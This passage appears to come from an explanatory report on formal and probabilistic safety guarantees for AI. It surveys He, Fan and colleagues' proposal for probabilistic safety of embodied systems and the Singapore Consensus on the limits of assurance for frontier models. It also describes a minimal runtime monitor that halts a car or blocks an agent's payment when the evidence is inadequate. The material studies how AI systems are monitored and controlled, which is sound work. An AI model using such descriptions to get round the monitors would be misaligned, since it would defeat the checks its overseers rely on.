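He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that proving robots and vehicles safe in every situation is impractical. They propose a research plan for proving that the probability of failure is below an agreed threshold, but they don't provide a working guarantee. This third kind of partial guarantee would cover the whole system but permit some failures. For aircraft, they cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish a rate that low, so they want to combine statistics with simulation. They warn, however, that a simulator that differs from the real world can make a system look safer than it is.

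More than a hundred researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, would behave. It added that further work might make useful guarantees possible, and that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. The contributors were not only sceptics, as they included Tegmark and David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework. Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which had set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop such guarantees. Even the 2026 competition dealt with networks far smaller than frontier models, and with much simpler properties than safe behaviour.

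*The Singapore Consensus* also cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems. Under this law, a controller generally has to be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. Jackson's 32-line monitor is an apparent exception because it enforces only one property and doesn't have to drive the car. It requires evidence from the controller and stops the car if the evidence is inadequate. The same approach could suit an AI agent that makes payments, because a bank can keep reliable records of payees and approvals, and refusing a payment is usually safe. An AI system that gives medical or political advice has no evidence comparable to a signed laser reading.
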